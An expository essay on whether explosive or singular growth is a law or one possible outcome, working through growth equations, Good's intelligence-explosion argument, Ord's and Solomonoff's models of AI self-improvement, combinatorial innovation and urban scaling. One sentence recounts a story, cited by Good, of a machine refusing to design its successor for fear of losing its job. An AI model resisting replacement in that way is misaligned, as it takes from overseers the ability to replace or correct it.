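# Is explosive growth a law or one possible outcome? Nonlinear models of social and technological change

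## The question and the argument for necessity

Growth is explosive when a quantity grows far faster than it ever has before. In some mathematical models of population, economic output and technology, this growth is so extreme that the quantity reaches infinity at a definite date. The best-known example is a curve, fitted to world population by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in 1960, that reaches infinity in November 2026.

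No real population or economy can be infinite, so such models matter for what they imply about the years before the date. One view is that runaway growth is a law, so any process that builds on its own results will accelerate and keep accelerating, wherever it occurs. The other view is that runaway growth is one possible outcome, which occurs only while particular conditions hold, and that the same process may instead grow steadily, level off or collapse. A forecaster can take past acceleration as good reason to expect more if there is a law, but otherwise has to find out whether the conditions still hold.

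### Feedback and rate equations

Both answers start from feedback, in which a quantity's level affects its own rate of change. The computer scientist Ed Felten uses a bank account as an example in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). An account that earns 1% of its current balance each year has a doubling time of about 70 years, whether it holds ten dollars or ten million. Growth at a constant percentage rate, and so with a constant doubling time, is exponential.

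A rate equation gives the speed at which a quantity changes at each level. The bank account follows dx/dt = kx, where x is the quantity (here, the balance), dx/dt is its rate of change over time and k is a constant. The relation between level and rate is linear because doubling the balance doubles the interest, although the balance plotted against time still curves upward. The relation is nonlinear if doubling the level does anything other than double the rate. In dx/dt = kx², for instance, doubling the level quadruples the rate, so the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity does.

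Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and both start out growing at 1% a year, so that k = 0.01.

| Rise in level | Time taken if dx/dt = 0.01x | Time taken if dx/dt = 0.01x² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 69.3 years | 50 years |
| 2 to 4 | 69.3 years | 25 years |
| 4 to 8 | 69.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 1 to 1,024 (ten doublings) | 693 years | 99.9 years |

In the right-hand column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before it. The sum 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … never exceeds 100 years, so the quantity passes every finite level before year 100. That date is a finite-time singularity, and growth towards one is singular growth, a term used in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on AI systems that help to build their successors. The two cases are hard to tell apart early on, since after ten years the quantities are 1.105 and 1.111.

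### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in human life. He wrote that this acceleration seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

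This is thin evidence for a law. It is one sentence about a single conversation, published after von Neumann's death, and it contains no mechanism and no date. Even the word "essential" may be accidental. In mathematics, a function takes almost every value again and again near an essential singularity, whereas the runaway quantity in the table has a tamer kind of singularity called a pole. It would be rash to rely much on the adjective, because Ulam (1957) described the first draft he sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as written in haste and still uncorrected. Von Neumann's record as a forecaster in the memoir is also mixed. Most of his guesses about the Second World War were right, but he wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately afterwards.

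Vinge, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, took the remark to concern normal technological progress, but he considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, had already defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had earlier held that an explosion would "clearly occur" once a machine was good enough to be put to work designing a better one.

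Good called his 1965 paper speculative, and he rated the arrival of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century only "more probable than not". But he was certain that such a machine, once built, would lead to an intelligence explosion.

That step has a gap. The premises imply that the machine can design a better one, but not how much better it will be or how long the work will take. Suppose there is an endless series of machines with abilities of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each improvement half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better successor, but none reaches 2. Good did consider one way the process might stall, citing a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement for fear of losing its job. He answered that the machine could still improve itself bit by bit by acquiring new equipment. This resolves the problem of unwilling machines,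 but not the case in which the machines are willing and the gains shrink.

### The meanings of "singularity" and "explosive growth"

Part of the disagreement is verbal. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of the term in the literature:

| Meaning | What the word refers to |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology, with linked economic and social change |
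| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | The creation of minds smarter than human ones |
| Prediction horizon | A point past which people today cannot foresee events |
| Phase transition | A shift to a new form of organisation |
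| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis |
| Inflexion point | The moment on an S-shaped curve when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite in finite time |

Only infinite progress matches the mathematical sense of "singularity", and Sandberg remarks that "few, if any" people find it plausible. An inflexion point, where growth starts to slow, is close to the opposite. Using the same name for all these ideas is harmful because critics can dismiss every version as unphysical by refuting the literal one, and defenders can slide from the modest claim that change is accelerating to a much stronger one.

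"Explosive growth" is also ambiguous. It may mean singular growth. It may mean super-exponential growth, in which the percentage rate rises without limit, so that the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential but need not reach infinity at any finite date. Or it may just mean growth at a high finite rate. An economy that moved from 3% growth a year to 30% and stayed there would double every 2.6 years instead of every 23. People living through the change would surely call it explosive, though growth at the new rate would still be exponential.

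In an exchange under Felten's post, Felten and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed sharply about the historical record, but neither expected infinite growth. Felten wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, and that virtually nothing in nature or society grows super-exponentially. Christiano objected in a comment that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run, with population growth rising from 0.001% a year to 1%. Yet he also thought that growth rates could not keep rising indefinitely. He wanted to know whether they could reach 10% or 100% a year, which he thought most people would count as a singularity.

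### The argument in five premises

Someone who wanted to prove that runaway growth is unavoidable would need an argument along these lines:

1. Progress feeds on itself: the level already reached affects the speed of further progress.
2. The return is more than proportional: doubling the level more than doubles the speed.
3. Growth of that kind diverges, which is to say that it reaches infinity in finite time.
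4. The relation between level and speed holds at every level and in every period.
5. Nothing outside the relation stops it.

Therefore explosive growth is necessary.

This is a reconstruction, and few authors assert all five premises. Good's argument requires progress to speed further progress, but he doesn't mention proportions in his "unquestionably" passage. Christiano allows in his comment that growth may have been faster than exponential in the past but denies that it can remain so at every level. Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the best-known claim that one pattern runs through all of evolution and technology. Yet in a discussion that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil found it hard to justify on theoretical grounds that knowledge should grow at a rate equal to its own size raised to a power above 1, which would make it infinite at a finite date. He thought it feasible to justify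 a weaker relation, size multiplied by its logarithm, which gives faster-than-exponential growth without diverging in this way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects growth to reach infinity. According to the essay, modellers typically claim only that the equation fits a substantial part of the path.

The premises also need different kinds of support. It is easy to grant that progress feeds on itself, but little follows from this, since a bank account earning interest does the same. Whether the return is more than proportional has to be measured, and the answer may differ between population, output and computing. The step from there to divergence is calculus, and it holds only if the return exceeds proportionality by enough. The claim that the relation holds at every level and in every period extends it to levels that nobody has observed,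 which calculus cannot justify. The last premise is that nothing outside the equation interferes, such as exhausted resources, wars, laws or a change of mind.

Sandberg notes that super-exponential growth or a finite-time singularity appears to be the usual outcome once a model includes efficiencies of scale. It is therefore unsurprising that the literature is full of models with these outcomes, and their number is poor evidence that the world behaves the same way. Each model shows what follows from assuming increasing returns, but that assumption still has to be checked against the thing modelled.

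### Three senses of "necessary"

Even if all five premises were true, the conclusion as worded would not follow. The premises would establish that growth does diverge, but not that it had to.

Swartz (1993), in *'The' Modal Fallacy*, illustrates the fallacy with his brother Paul. If Paul is the father of a girl and two boys, he has to have a son. Paul is the father of a girl and two boys, so it seems to follow that he has to have a son. That conclusion is false, because he might have had no children. The confusion arises because English puts "has to" in the second half of the conditional, although the necessity applies to the whole conditional.

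"If returns are increasing and nothing interferes, growth must diverge" has the same form. Let C stand for the conditions, D for divergence and □ for "necessarily". Mathematically, we can prove □(C → D), meaning that necessarily, if the conditions hold, growth diverges. If C is true, D follows. To reach □D, that growth necessarily diverges, we would also need □C, a proof that the conditions had to hold. The conditional also implies that if growth levels off, at least one of the conditions was not met.

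Claiming that explosive growth is probable rather than certain does not avoid the problem. Swartz supposes that 98% of pneumonia patients recover and that Josephine has pneumonia. But she is over eighty, and for such patients the figure might be 23%. She also has congestive heart failure, and for those patients it might be 11%. Each figure is right relative to the facts it is based on, but none is Josephine's chance of recovery independent of which facts are considered. A forecaster who calls explosive growth 98% likely because one curve has fitted the past faces the same problem, because a single fact about fertility or energy supply could change the figure completely.

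The word "necessary" also covers at least three different claims about growth. One is that a result follows mathematically, which holds whatever the world is like. For example, if dx/dt = 0.01x² and x starts at 1, then x reaches infinity in 100 years, and this would be true even if nothing had ever grown.

To call something necessary under the laws of nature is to make a claim about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* counts a statement as physically necessary if the laws of physics entail it, and as physically possible if it is consistent with them. Its example of a physical possibility is a train travelling at 150 miles per hour, which the laws allow but do not make inevitable. Rapid growth over a limited period may well have the same status. A growth relation would count as a law in its own right only if it held wherever its conditions were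 met, including in cases that have never occurred.

Explosive growth would be inevitable in a further, practical sense if nobody had a workable way to prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* includes modal statements that are true because of insurmountable practical obstacles. Whether such obstacles exist here depends on institutions, incentives and what people are prepared to do, all of which can change. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions restrictions on self-improving AI such as speed limits on monthly gains in capability, enforced pauses and bans on certain approaches. If any of these would work, explosive growth in AI is not inevitable in practice, even if the growth equation is accurate when no restrictions apply. If none would work, the growth could be unstoppable for decades without following from a law that also covers other technologies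 or other centuries.

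## When a growth equation reaches infinity in finite time

Premise 3 of the argument for necessity is that growth reaches infinity in finite time whenever doubling the level more than doubles the speed of growth. This holds for the equation most modellers use, but it fails for some equations with slightly weaker returns and for every model in which a round of feedback takes some minimum time.

### The power-law equation

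Modellers usually allow for stronger or weaker returns by writing dx/dt = kx^p, where p is the growth exponent. Doubling x multiplies the speed of growth by 2^p, so returns are proportional when p = 1 and more than proportional when p is above 1.

To solve the equation, put everything involving x on one side and everything involving time on the other:

x^(−p) dx = k dt

Suppose x starts at x0 when t = 0. Integrating both sides from there gives, for any p except 1,

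(x^(1−p) − x0^(1−p)) / (1 − p) = kt

and solving for x gives

x(t) = [x0^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

If p is below 1, the bracket grows steadily for ever. The quantity then grows roughly like a power of time (t² for p = 0.5, t^10 for p = 0.9), and its percentage growth rate keeps falling. If p is exactly 1, the integral on the left is a logarithm instead, and the solution is the exponential x0·e^(kt). If p is above 1, the bracket shrinks as time passes, and because the outer power is now negative, x goes to infinity as the bracket goes to zero. That happens at

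T = 1/((p − 1) k x0^(p−1))

Here are three quantities that start at 1 with k = 0.1 a year, so that each begins by growing at 10% a year.

| Years elapsed | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 50 | 57.7 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 90 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 99 | 974 | 19,930 | 10^20 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

After ten years, the outer columns each differ from the exponential by about 5%. After a hundred years, the right-hand column is infinite, even though its returns are only slightly more than proportional. The quantity has to grow 1,024-fold before its percentage growth rate doubles from 10% to 20%. The quantity first doubles after 6.7 years, and each later doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years.

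In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) recalled his surprise that merely setting the exponent to 2 produced a singularity. He then lowered the exponent towards 1 and found that the singularity moved further into the future but disappeared only when the exponent was exactly 1. With the starting values in the table, the singularity occurs after 10 years for an exponent of 2, 100 years for 1.1 and 1,000 years for 1.01.

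In the formula for T, k x0^(p−1) is the percentage growth rate at the start, so the time left is 1 divided by the product of (p − 1) and that rate. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, gives an example with p = 2. He supposes that machine intelligence doubles every 18 months, as processor performance has, until it equals that of its human designers and takes over their work. Its growth rate is then proportional to its own level. Doubling every 18 months is a continuous rate of about 46% a year, so the singularity comes 1/0.46, or about 2.2, years after the takeover. Kendiukhov treats the figures as an illustration, and the result depends mostly on the choice of p = 2. With the same growth rate and p = 1.1, the wait would be about 22 years.

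### A test for any growth equation

Nothing obliges a real feedback to follow a power of x. More generally the equation is dx/dt = f(x), where f is any rule that assigns a speed to each level. Toby Ord of Oxford University, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gets the date of divergence by adding up the time the climb takes. At level x the quantity rises at speed f(x), so a small rise dx takes a time dx/f(x). The whole climb takes

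T = ∫ dx/f(x), from x0 to infinity

The quantity reaches a singularity if this integral is finite and f stays positive at every level from x0 upwards. If f falls to zero at some level, the quantity never gets past it, however steeply f rises higher up.

For f(x) = x² and a start at 1, the integral of 1/f(x) equals 1, so the quantity diverges at time 1. For f(x) = x, the integral up to a level X is log X (the natural logarithm), which has no upper limit, so the quantity does not reach infinity in finite time. The function f(x) = x log x lies between the two. Its percentage growth rate is log x, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. Substituting u = log x turns the integral into ∫ du/u, or log u, which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly, so there is no finite-time singularity.

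The same substitution, x = e^u, shows that x instead grows doubly exponentially from any starting value x0 above 1. Since u grows at a rate equal to itself, it is exponential, so x is the exponential of an exponential. The solution is x0^(e^t).

This process can grow much faster than one that reaches infinity in finite time. Moravec solved a close relative, dx/dt = x(1 + log x), which can start from 1. With the same initial growth of 10% a year as the curves in the table, it reaches 5.57 after ten years, when the curve with p = 1.1 is at 2.87. After fifty years it is at about 10^64, against 1,024. After ninety-nine years it has more than 8,600 digits, against 21 for the p = 1.1 curve, which is about to become infinite. The p = 1.1 curve overtakes it only in the last 10^−954 of a year before the singularity. Whether an equation has a singularity depends on its behaviour as x increases without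 limit, which can be a very poor guide to how fast it grows at any value that matters.

The boundary between the two kinds of growth is also very fine. Squaring the logarithmic factor, so that dx/dt = x(1 + log x)², brings back a singularity, at t = 1 if x starts from 1, and Moravec found that any power of that factor above 1 has the same effect. Multiplying x log x by log(log x) gives a triple exponential but no singularity. Adding another nested logarithm gives a quadruple exponential, and the series can be extended indefinitely. Moravec wondered whether its limit would be a function "only infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity".

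Kurzweil and Ord each offer a reason why a real process might land in so narrow a gap. Kurzweil, as quoted by Sandberg, said that the value of the internet to him grows with the logarithm of the number of users. Multiplying that value by the number of users gives a total that grows as n log n, rather than the n² of Metcalfe's law. Ord separately arrived at a similar explanation for research: if each researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another, total progress follows x log x. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is backed by a measurement of the logarithmic relationship. Ord concedes that the gap is narrow and that duplicated effort, or ideas becoming harder to find, could easily push a process out of it.

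Rising growth rates don't prove that a singularity is approaching. Suppose a quantity grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. As Ord points out, if this pattern continues, the quantity follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Someone who considered only the power-law equation would wrongly conclude that p is above 1 and try to calculate the date of a singularity.

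### Feedback in discrete rounds

In a differential equation, every gain starts producing further gains at once, but real feedback takes time. Ord gives the example of a microphone that howls because it is too near its loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. The steps are so short that a continuous equation describes them well enough. Designing, building and testing a new generation of machines may take months or years, and a continuous equation is a much worse approximation of feedback that slow.

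Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, by analogy with populations and epidemics. Suppose first that the generation time is fixed at one year and that x grows by x² each year. Starting from 1, x goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. With the same starting value, the solution to the corresponding differential equation, dx/dt = x², reaches infinity at the end of the first year, when the yearly version has reached 2.

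The yearly version stays finite at every date, whatever f is. Only finitely many rounds occur before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. This holds even if each round adds e^x, which produces a tower of exponentials that gains a level every year. It also holds if rounds vary in length, as long as none is shorter than some fixed minimum.

If each gain needs some fixed time before it can contribute, the quantity cannot become infinite in finite time, even when rounds overlap and new projects start before old ones finish. The growth rate at any moment depends on the level one delay earlier, which was finite, so the quantity stays finite through the first delay period. The same reasoning applies to each later delay period.

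The fixed generation time rules out a singularity, which is easy to miss if you look only at doubling times. In the sequence above, the fifth round multiplies the quantity by 1,807, which is almost eleven doublings in a year, or one every 34 days. In later rounds the doubling time approaches zero, but the generation time is still one year.

For a singularity in a process that moves in rounds, then, the rounds themselves have to get shorter. Ord proves a theorem that settles how much shorter. Let T_n be the length of round n and let ΔA_n be the gain it brings. There is a singularity if and only if

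- the round lengths T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … have a finite sum, and
- the gains ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … add up to infinity.

The proof has three cases. If the lengths of the rounds have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, so the quantity is still finite on that date. If the gains from the rounds have a finite sum, the quantity stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If the lengths have a finite sum and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a definite date, and the quantity passes every finite level before that date.

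Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases, which we can put numbers to. First, let the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, and let each round multiply the quantity by 2 raised to the power of its current level. Starting from 1, the quantity has 620 digits after four rounds, which take a little over two years. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so there is no singularity. Now let round n last 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, and add only 1/n to the quantity. The lengths now have a finite sum, about 100.6 years, while the gains add up to infinity, so there is a singularity. Seven months before it, the quantity has gained about 516.

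On this account, a singularity depends mostly on the rounds getting shorter. The gain per round need not grow, and can even shrink, provided it does not shrink too quickly.

### Machines that speed up their own improvement

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the machine learning pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985) built a model in which each doubling takes less time than the last. He observed that the computing power a dollar could buy was doubling about every four years, and assumed that the pace of this progress was proportional to the size of the computer science community. If AI systems joined the community and doubled its size, the doubling time would fall to two years. That would make further AI systems cheaper, so more could join and shorten the doubling time again.

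His own version is continuous. Let c be the size of the community, set to 1 at the start, and x the computing power per dollar, also set to 1. Spending at rate R on AI enlarges the community at the rate dc/dt = Rx, while the percentage growth rate of x is Ac. The constant A is 0.1733, chosen so that x doubles every four years when c = 1. Differentiating the equation for c and substituting the one for x gives d²c/dt² = Ac·dc/dt, which integrates to

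dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The right-hand side is positive for all c ≥ 1 and grows like c², so it passes the integral test for any positive R. Solomonoff calculated that c reaches infinity after 4.62 years if R = 1, which means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy AI capacity equal to that of the whole human community. Cutting R to a tenth increases the time to 11.11 years, and cutting it to a hundredth increases it to 21.51 years, which is less than five times as long as with R = 1.

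Ord reduces the idea to a sequence of rounds. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and their first doubling of computing speed takes 2 years. Running twice as fast, they need 1 year for the next doubling, then six months, then three months. The rounds take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years in total, and the speed doubles in every round, so both conditions of the theorem hold and there is a singularity at year 4.

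Suppose that every doubling takes at least a month, because people or machines have to fabricate and install the new chips.

| Computing speed (start = 1) | Date with no floor | Date with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 32 | 3.88 years | 3.88 years |
| 1,024 | 3.996 years | 4.29 years |
| 1,048,576 | 3.999996 years | 5.13 years |
| Infinite | 4 years | never |

The floor has no effect for the first five rounds. After that, the speed doubles once a month, which is exponential growth of 4,096-fold a year. If the floor were six months, speed would instead settle into growing fourfold a year. If each round added a fixed amount to the speed instead of doubling it, growth would be linear once rounds reached the floor. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

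If there is no floor, speed doesn't have to double each round for the total time to be finite. Ord credits Moravec with working out how much speed-up is enough. If the machines of generation n are n times as fast as the first, then a first round of 2 years leads to rounds of 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. A million rounds take nearly 29 years, and the total grows without limit. If they are n² times as fast, the total is only 3.3 years. The exact condition is that the speed-up grows faster than n log n, faster than n log n log(log n), and so on down the same chain of logarithms as before. Steady improvement well short of exponential would therefore be enough, as long as it could continue without end.

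Solomonoff considered the continued exponential fall in the cost of computing the critical part of his equations. He wrote that it had lasted so far only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and that he had only faith, based on past performance, that more would be discovered. He did not expect growth to reach infinity, but with R = 0.1, he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years before the calculated date.

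### Innovation by combination

Another line of work tries to derive explosive growth from how inventions arise. In the biologist Stuart Kauffman's theory of the adjacent possible, new things arise by combining existing ones, so each new thing makes more combinations possible. The theory's central formula is called the TAP equation. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, use it to explain accelerating series as different as world population and the milestones of evolution.

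If M items exist at time t, then without losses the number at the next step is

M(t+1) = M(t) + A_1·(number of single items) + A_2·(number of pairs) + A_3·(number of triples) + …

where each A is the share of those combinations that yields something new. Four items offer 4 singles, 6 pairs, 4 triples and 1 set of four, 15 in all. In general there are 2^M − 1 combinations, so ten items offer 1,023 and twenty offer more than a million. If every combination has the same chance A of success, each step adds A(2^M − 1) items.

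In the continuous version this becomes dM/dt ≈ a·2^M, where a is the success rate per unit of time. M diverges at time 2^(−M0)/(a·log 2), where M0 is the starting number of items. It still diverges in finite time if larger combinations are less likely to succeed. Bellina and colleagues let the chance of success fall geometrically with size, as α^k for a combination of k items, and the sum over all combinations still grows exponentially with M, as (1 + α)^M. If only pairs count, there are about M²/2 combinations, which gives the power-law equation with p = 2.

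Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had already used the exponential form in a model of computing, where computer speed V is the exponential of accumulated knowledge W. Humans working at a steady pace add to W at a constant rate, which gives the familiar exponential growth of computer speed. If computers produce all the knowledge, W grows at rate e^W and reaches infinity in finite time. In terms of speed, dV/dt = V², which is the p = 2 case again. Sandberg reports that Moravec came to regard an exponential link between knowledge and speed as far too optimistic, but also found singularities with several weaker links.

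The stepwise TAP equation behaves differently from the continuous one. Start with ten items and a success rate of one in a thousand per step, and allow fractions of an item:

| Steps | Items, updating once per step | Items, continuous version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 13.1 | infinite since step 1.41 |
| 3 | 21.9 | – |
| 4 | about 3,900 | – |
| 5 | about 10^1181 | – |

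Bellina and colleagues conclude that the singularity comes from taking the continuous limit of an inherently discrete model, and that real systems have no singularity because they are discrete and finite. The mathematics of the discrete version supports them, but their case that this version is the realistic one is weaker. They introduce the continuous version because, they say, most real situations unfold in continuous time, yet they later describe the discrete versions as typically closer to the actual dynamics.

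Inventions and people come in whole numbers, but that alone does not prevent a singularity. Suppose items arrive one at a time, with a wait of 1/n² years before the nth. The waits sum to about 1.6 years while the number of items grows to infinity, so the process is singular by Ord's theorem. The stepwise TAP equation stays finite because it updates only once per fixed time step. Whether inventors face a similar limit depends on how long it takes to turn a combination into something that others can build on.

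Combination does not always lead to explosive growth. For patents in the United States, Bellina and colleagues treat each patent as a combination of technological codes, the categories under which the patent office files inventions. The number of patents grows exponentially with the number of codes, as the theory predicts. But until about 1980 the number of codes grew linearly with time, so the number of patents grew only exponentially with time. A singularity requires the products of combination to become ingredients for new combinations, and in this model new patents mostly do not become new codes.

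### Whether singularities are the normal case

Contrary to Ord, Sandberg regards singularities as the generic result of increasing returns, and he criticises economists for choosing equations that avoid them. Whether he is right depends on the class of equation.

| Kind of model | When it has a singularity | Is all super-exponential growth singular? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, dx/dt = kx^p | p above 1 | Yes |
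| Continuous, dx/dt = f(x) | f always positive, integral of 1/f finite | No: x log x is an exception |
| Rounds with a minimum length | Never | No: none of it is |
| Rounds that can shrink to nothing | Lengths have a finite sum, gains an infinite one | No |

For the power-law equation, the claim always holds. A value of p picked at random would almost never be exactly 1, so growth would almost always be either slower than exponential or singular. Models with several feedbacks also support the claim, because their exponents combine. Sandberg describes one in which both capital and existing technology help to produce new technology. With a fixed population, this model has a singularity if the two exponents add up to more than 1, even when neither feedback is strong enough to cause one alone.

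Kurzweil obtained doubly exponential growth from a model that assumes computing resources increase exponentially by themselves. Sandberg objects that any positive feedback from knowledge to those resources would produce a finite-time singularity. For continuous equations in general, this claim needs a small correction. It holds if resources grow as any positive power of knowledge, however small. If they grow only as the logarithm of knowledge, the feedback is still positive, but knowledge x then grows at a rate proportional to x log x and does not reach infinity in finite time.

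Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whose argument Sandberg summarises, would exclude singular equations altogether. They argue that knowledge cannot become infinite in finite time and should not start from zero at a finite date in the past. The power-law equation meets both conditions only when p = 1. In the example above, the curve with p = 1.1 becomes infinite 100 years after the start, and the curve with p = 0.9, traced backwards, was zero 100 years before it. Sandberg replies that there is no reason to require such a simplified equation to hold for all time. That is a good reason to use the equation over a limited period, but not to believe the date at which it diverges.

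Once rounds have a minimum length, the claim that singularities are generic is false, and Ord is right to call super-exponential growth without a singularity the default. But growth can still be fast. If gains on the earlier curve with p = 1.1 feed back only once a year, it reaches roughly 3 billion at year 100, when the continuous version becomes infinite. With p = 1 and the same yearly rounds, it would reach 13,781.

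## Other outcomes of self-reinforcing growth

The growth equations in the previous section have no term that limits growth. If a model includes upkeep, a ceiling, a resource that can run out or a delayed limit on growth, the same feedback can lead to a plateau, a collapse or a cycle. The outcome depends on the parameters, the starting level and what the modeller left out.

### The city-growth equation

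Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, start from a budget. A city of X people takes in resources Y and spends them on two things: maintaining its inhabitants, at a cost of R per person per year, and adding new ones, at a cost of E each. So

Y = RX + E·dX/dt

They assume that resources follow a power of population, Y = Y0·X^b. Rearranging gives

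dX/dt = aX^b − cX

with a = Y0/E and c = R/E. The first term is the feedback, with b as its growth exponent, and the second is upkeep. Substituting u = X^(1−b) makes the equation linear in u, so it has an exact solution, which takes one of three forms:

- If b is below 1, the city approaches a fixed size, (a/c)^(1/(1−b)), from any starting size. A small city follows an S-shaped curve towards it, and this slowing near a ceiling is called saturation.
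- If b is exactly 1, the population changes exponentially, growing if a is larger than c and shrinking if it is smaller.
- If b is above 1, there is a threshold at (c/a)^(1/(b−1)). A city that starts above it reaches infinity in finite time, and a city that starts below it shrinks to nothing.

With b = 2, a = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the threshold is 10.

| Years elapsed | Start at 9 | Start at 10 | Start at 11 |
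|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 10 | 30.5 |
| 24 | 4.5 | 10 | infinite |

All three columns have the same equation and the same increasing returns. Without the upkeep term, even the start at 9 would reach infinity, after about 11 years. (In one passage Bettencourt and colleagues state the condition the wrong way round, with divergence below the threshold, but the equation gives the result shown here.)

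"Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities" is best known for the claim that a city with b above 1 can escape collapse only by innovating ever faster. Resources are limited, so the city never reaches the singularity. In the paper's model, it eventually shrinks unless a major innovation resets the parameters and starts a new cycle of growth.

With a and c fixed, a city above the threshold only moves further away from it, so it can collapse only if something changes a or c. Suppose scarcity cuts a from 0.01 to 0.004 when the city in the example has reached 20. The threshold jumps from 10 to 25, and the city starts to shrink. This is a reasonable account of how scarcity could cause collapse, but the equation doesn't include scarcity.

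The acceleration follows from the equation if innovations have to arrive before each singularity. The time available falls roughly as 1/X^(b−1), and Bettencourt and colleagues estimate it at a few decades for a large city. With b = 1.15, a city ten times as large has about 29% less time. If the city doubles in every interval, the intervals shrink by a constant factor, so their sum is finite. With a first interval of 50 years, infinitely many innovations have to fit into about 506 years, so the resets only delay the singularity.

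Bettencourt and colleagues support the cycles with a plot of New York City's growth rate, which shows periods of accelerating growth separated by brief slowdowns. An exponent of 1.09 fits the intervals well. But this evidence comes from one city, and other causes, such as waves of immigration, could also make its growth rate rise and fall.

### Whether real cities have an exponent above 1

To measure exponents, Bettencourt and colleagues compared many cities of different sizes at about the same date.

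| Quantity | Place and year | Exponent | Effect of doubling the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | United States, 2001 | 1.27 | × 2.41 |
| Serious crimes | United States, 2003 | 1.16 | × 2.23 |
| GDP | China, 2002 | 1.15 | × 2.22 |
| Total wages | United States, 2002 | 1.12 | × 2.17 |
| Housing | United States, 1990 | 1.00 | × 2.00 |
| Length of electrical cables | Germany, 2002 | 0.87 | × 1.83 |
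| Petrol stations | United States, 2001 | 0.77 | × 1.71 |

Exponents are above 1 for quantities linked to wealth and innovation and below 1 for infrastructure. The growth equation requires a single exponent for all of a city's resources, so the choice of what to count as resources could by itself determine whether the model diverges.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, reanalysed economic output in 366 American metropolitan areas and also found an exponent of 1.12. The power law accounted for only 24% of the variance in output per person, compared with 96% of the variance in total output. The 96% figure is high largely because big cities have big totals whatever their productivity. A straight proportional relation would account for 94% even if output per person had nothing to do with city size.

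Shalizi then fitted other curves to output per person. A logarithmic curve, which keeps rising but more and more slowly, and a logistic curve, which levels off, did about as well as the power law. When he generated artificial data from the logistic curve and fitted a power law to the totals, the median exponent was again 1.12.

These curves are nearly identical over the range of real cities, but they lead to very different growth when put into the city-growth equation. For a city large enough to cover its upkeep, the power law gives a singularity. The logarithmic curve makes total resources grow as X log X, which gives doubly exponential growth without a singularity. The logistic curve eventually gives ordinary exponential growth.

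Shalizi also has a different explanation for why larger cities are richer. Specialists such as surgeons need many customers, so they settle in central places. In the 133 cities with complete data, he controlled for the shares of four industries: information technology, finance, professional services and company management. The remaining effect of city size was indistinguishable from zero.

The result can also depend on how a city's boundary is drawn. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013) defines city boundaries in England and Wales in thousands of ways, using population density and commuting. Most indicators were proportional to population regardless of the boundary. *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017) reports that income in the United States rises more than proportionally with population for some boundary definitions, including all those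 tested with a density cut-off below 15 people per hectare.

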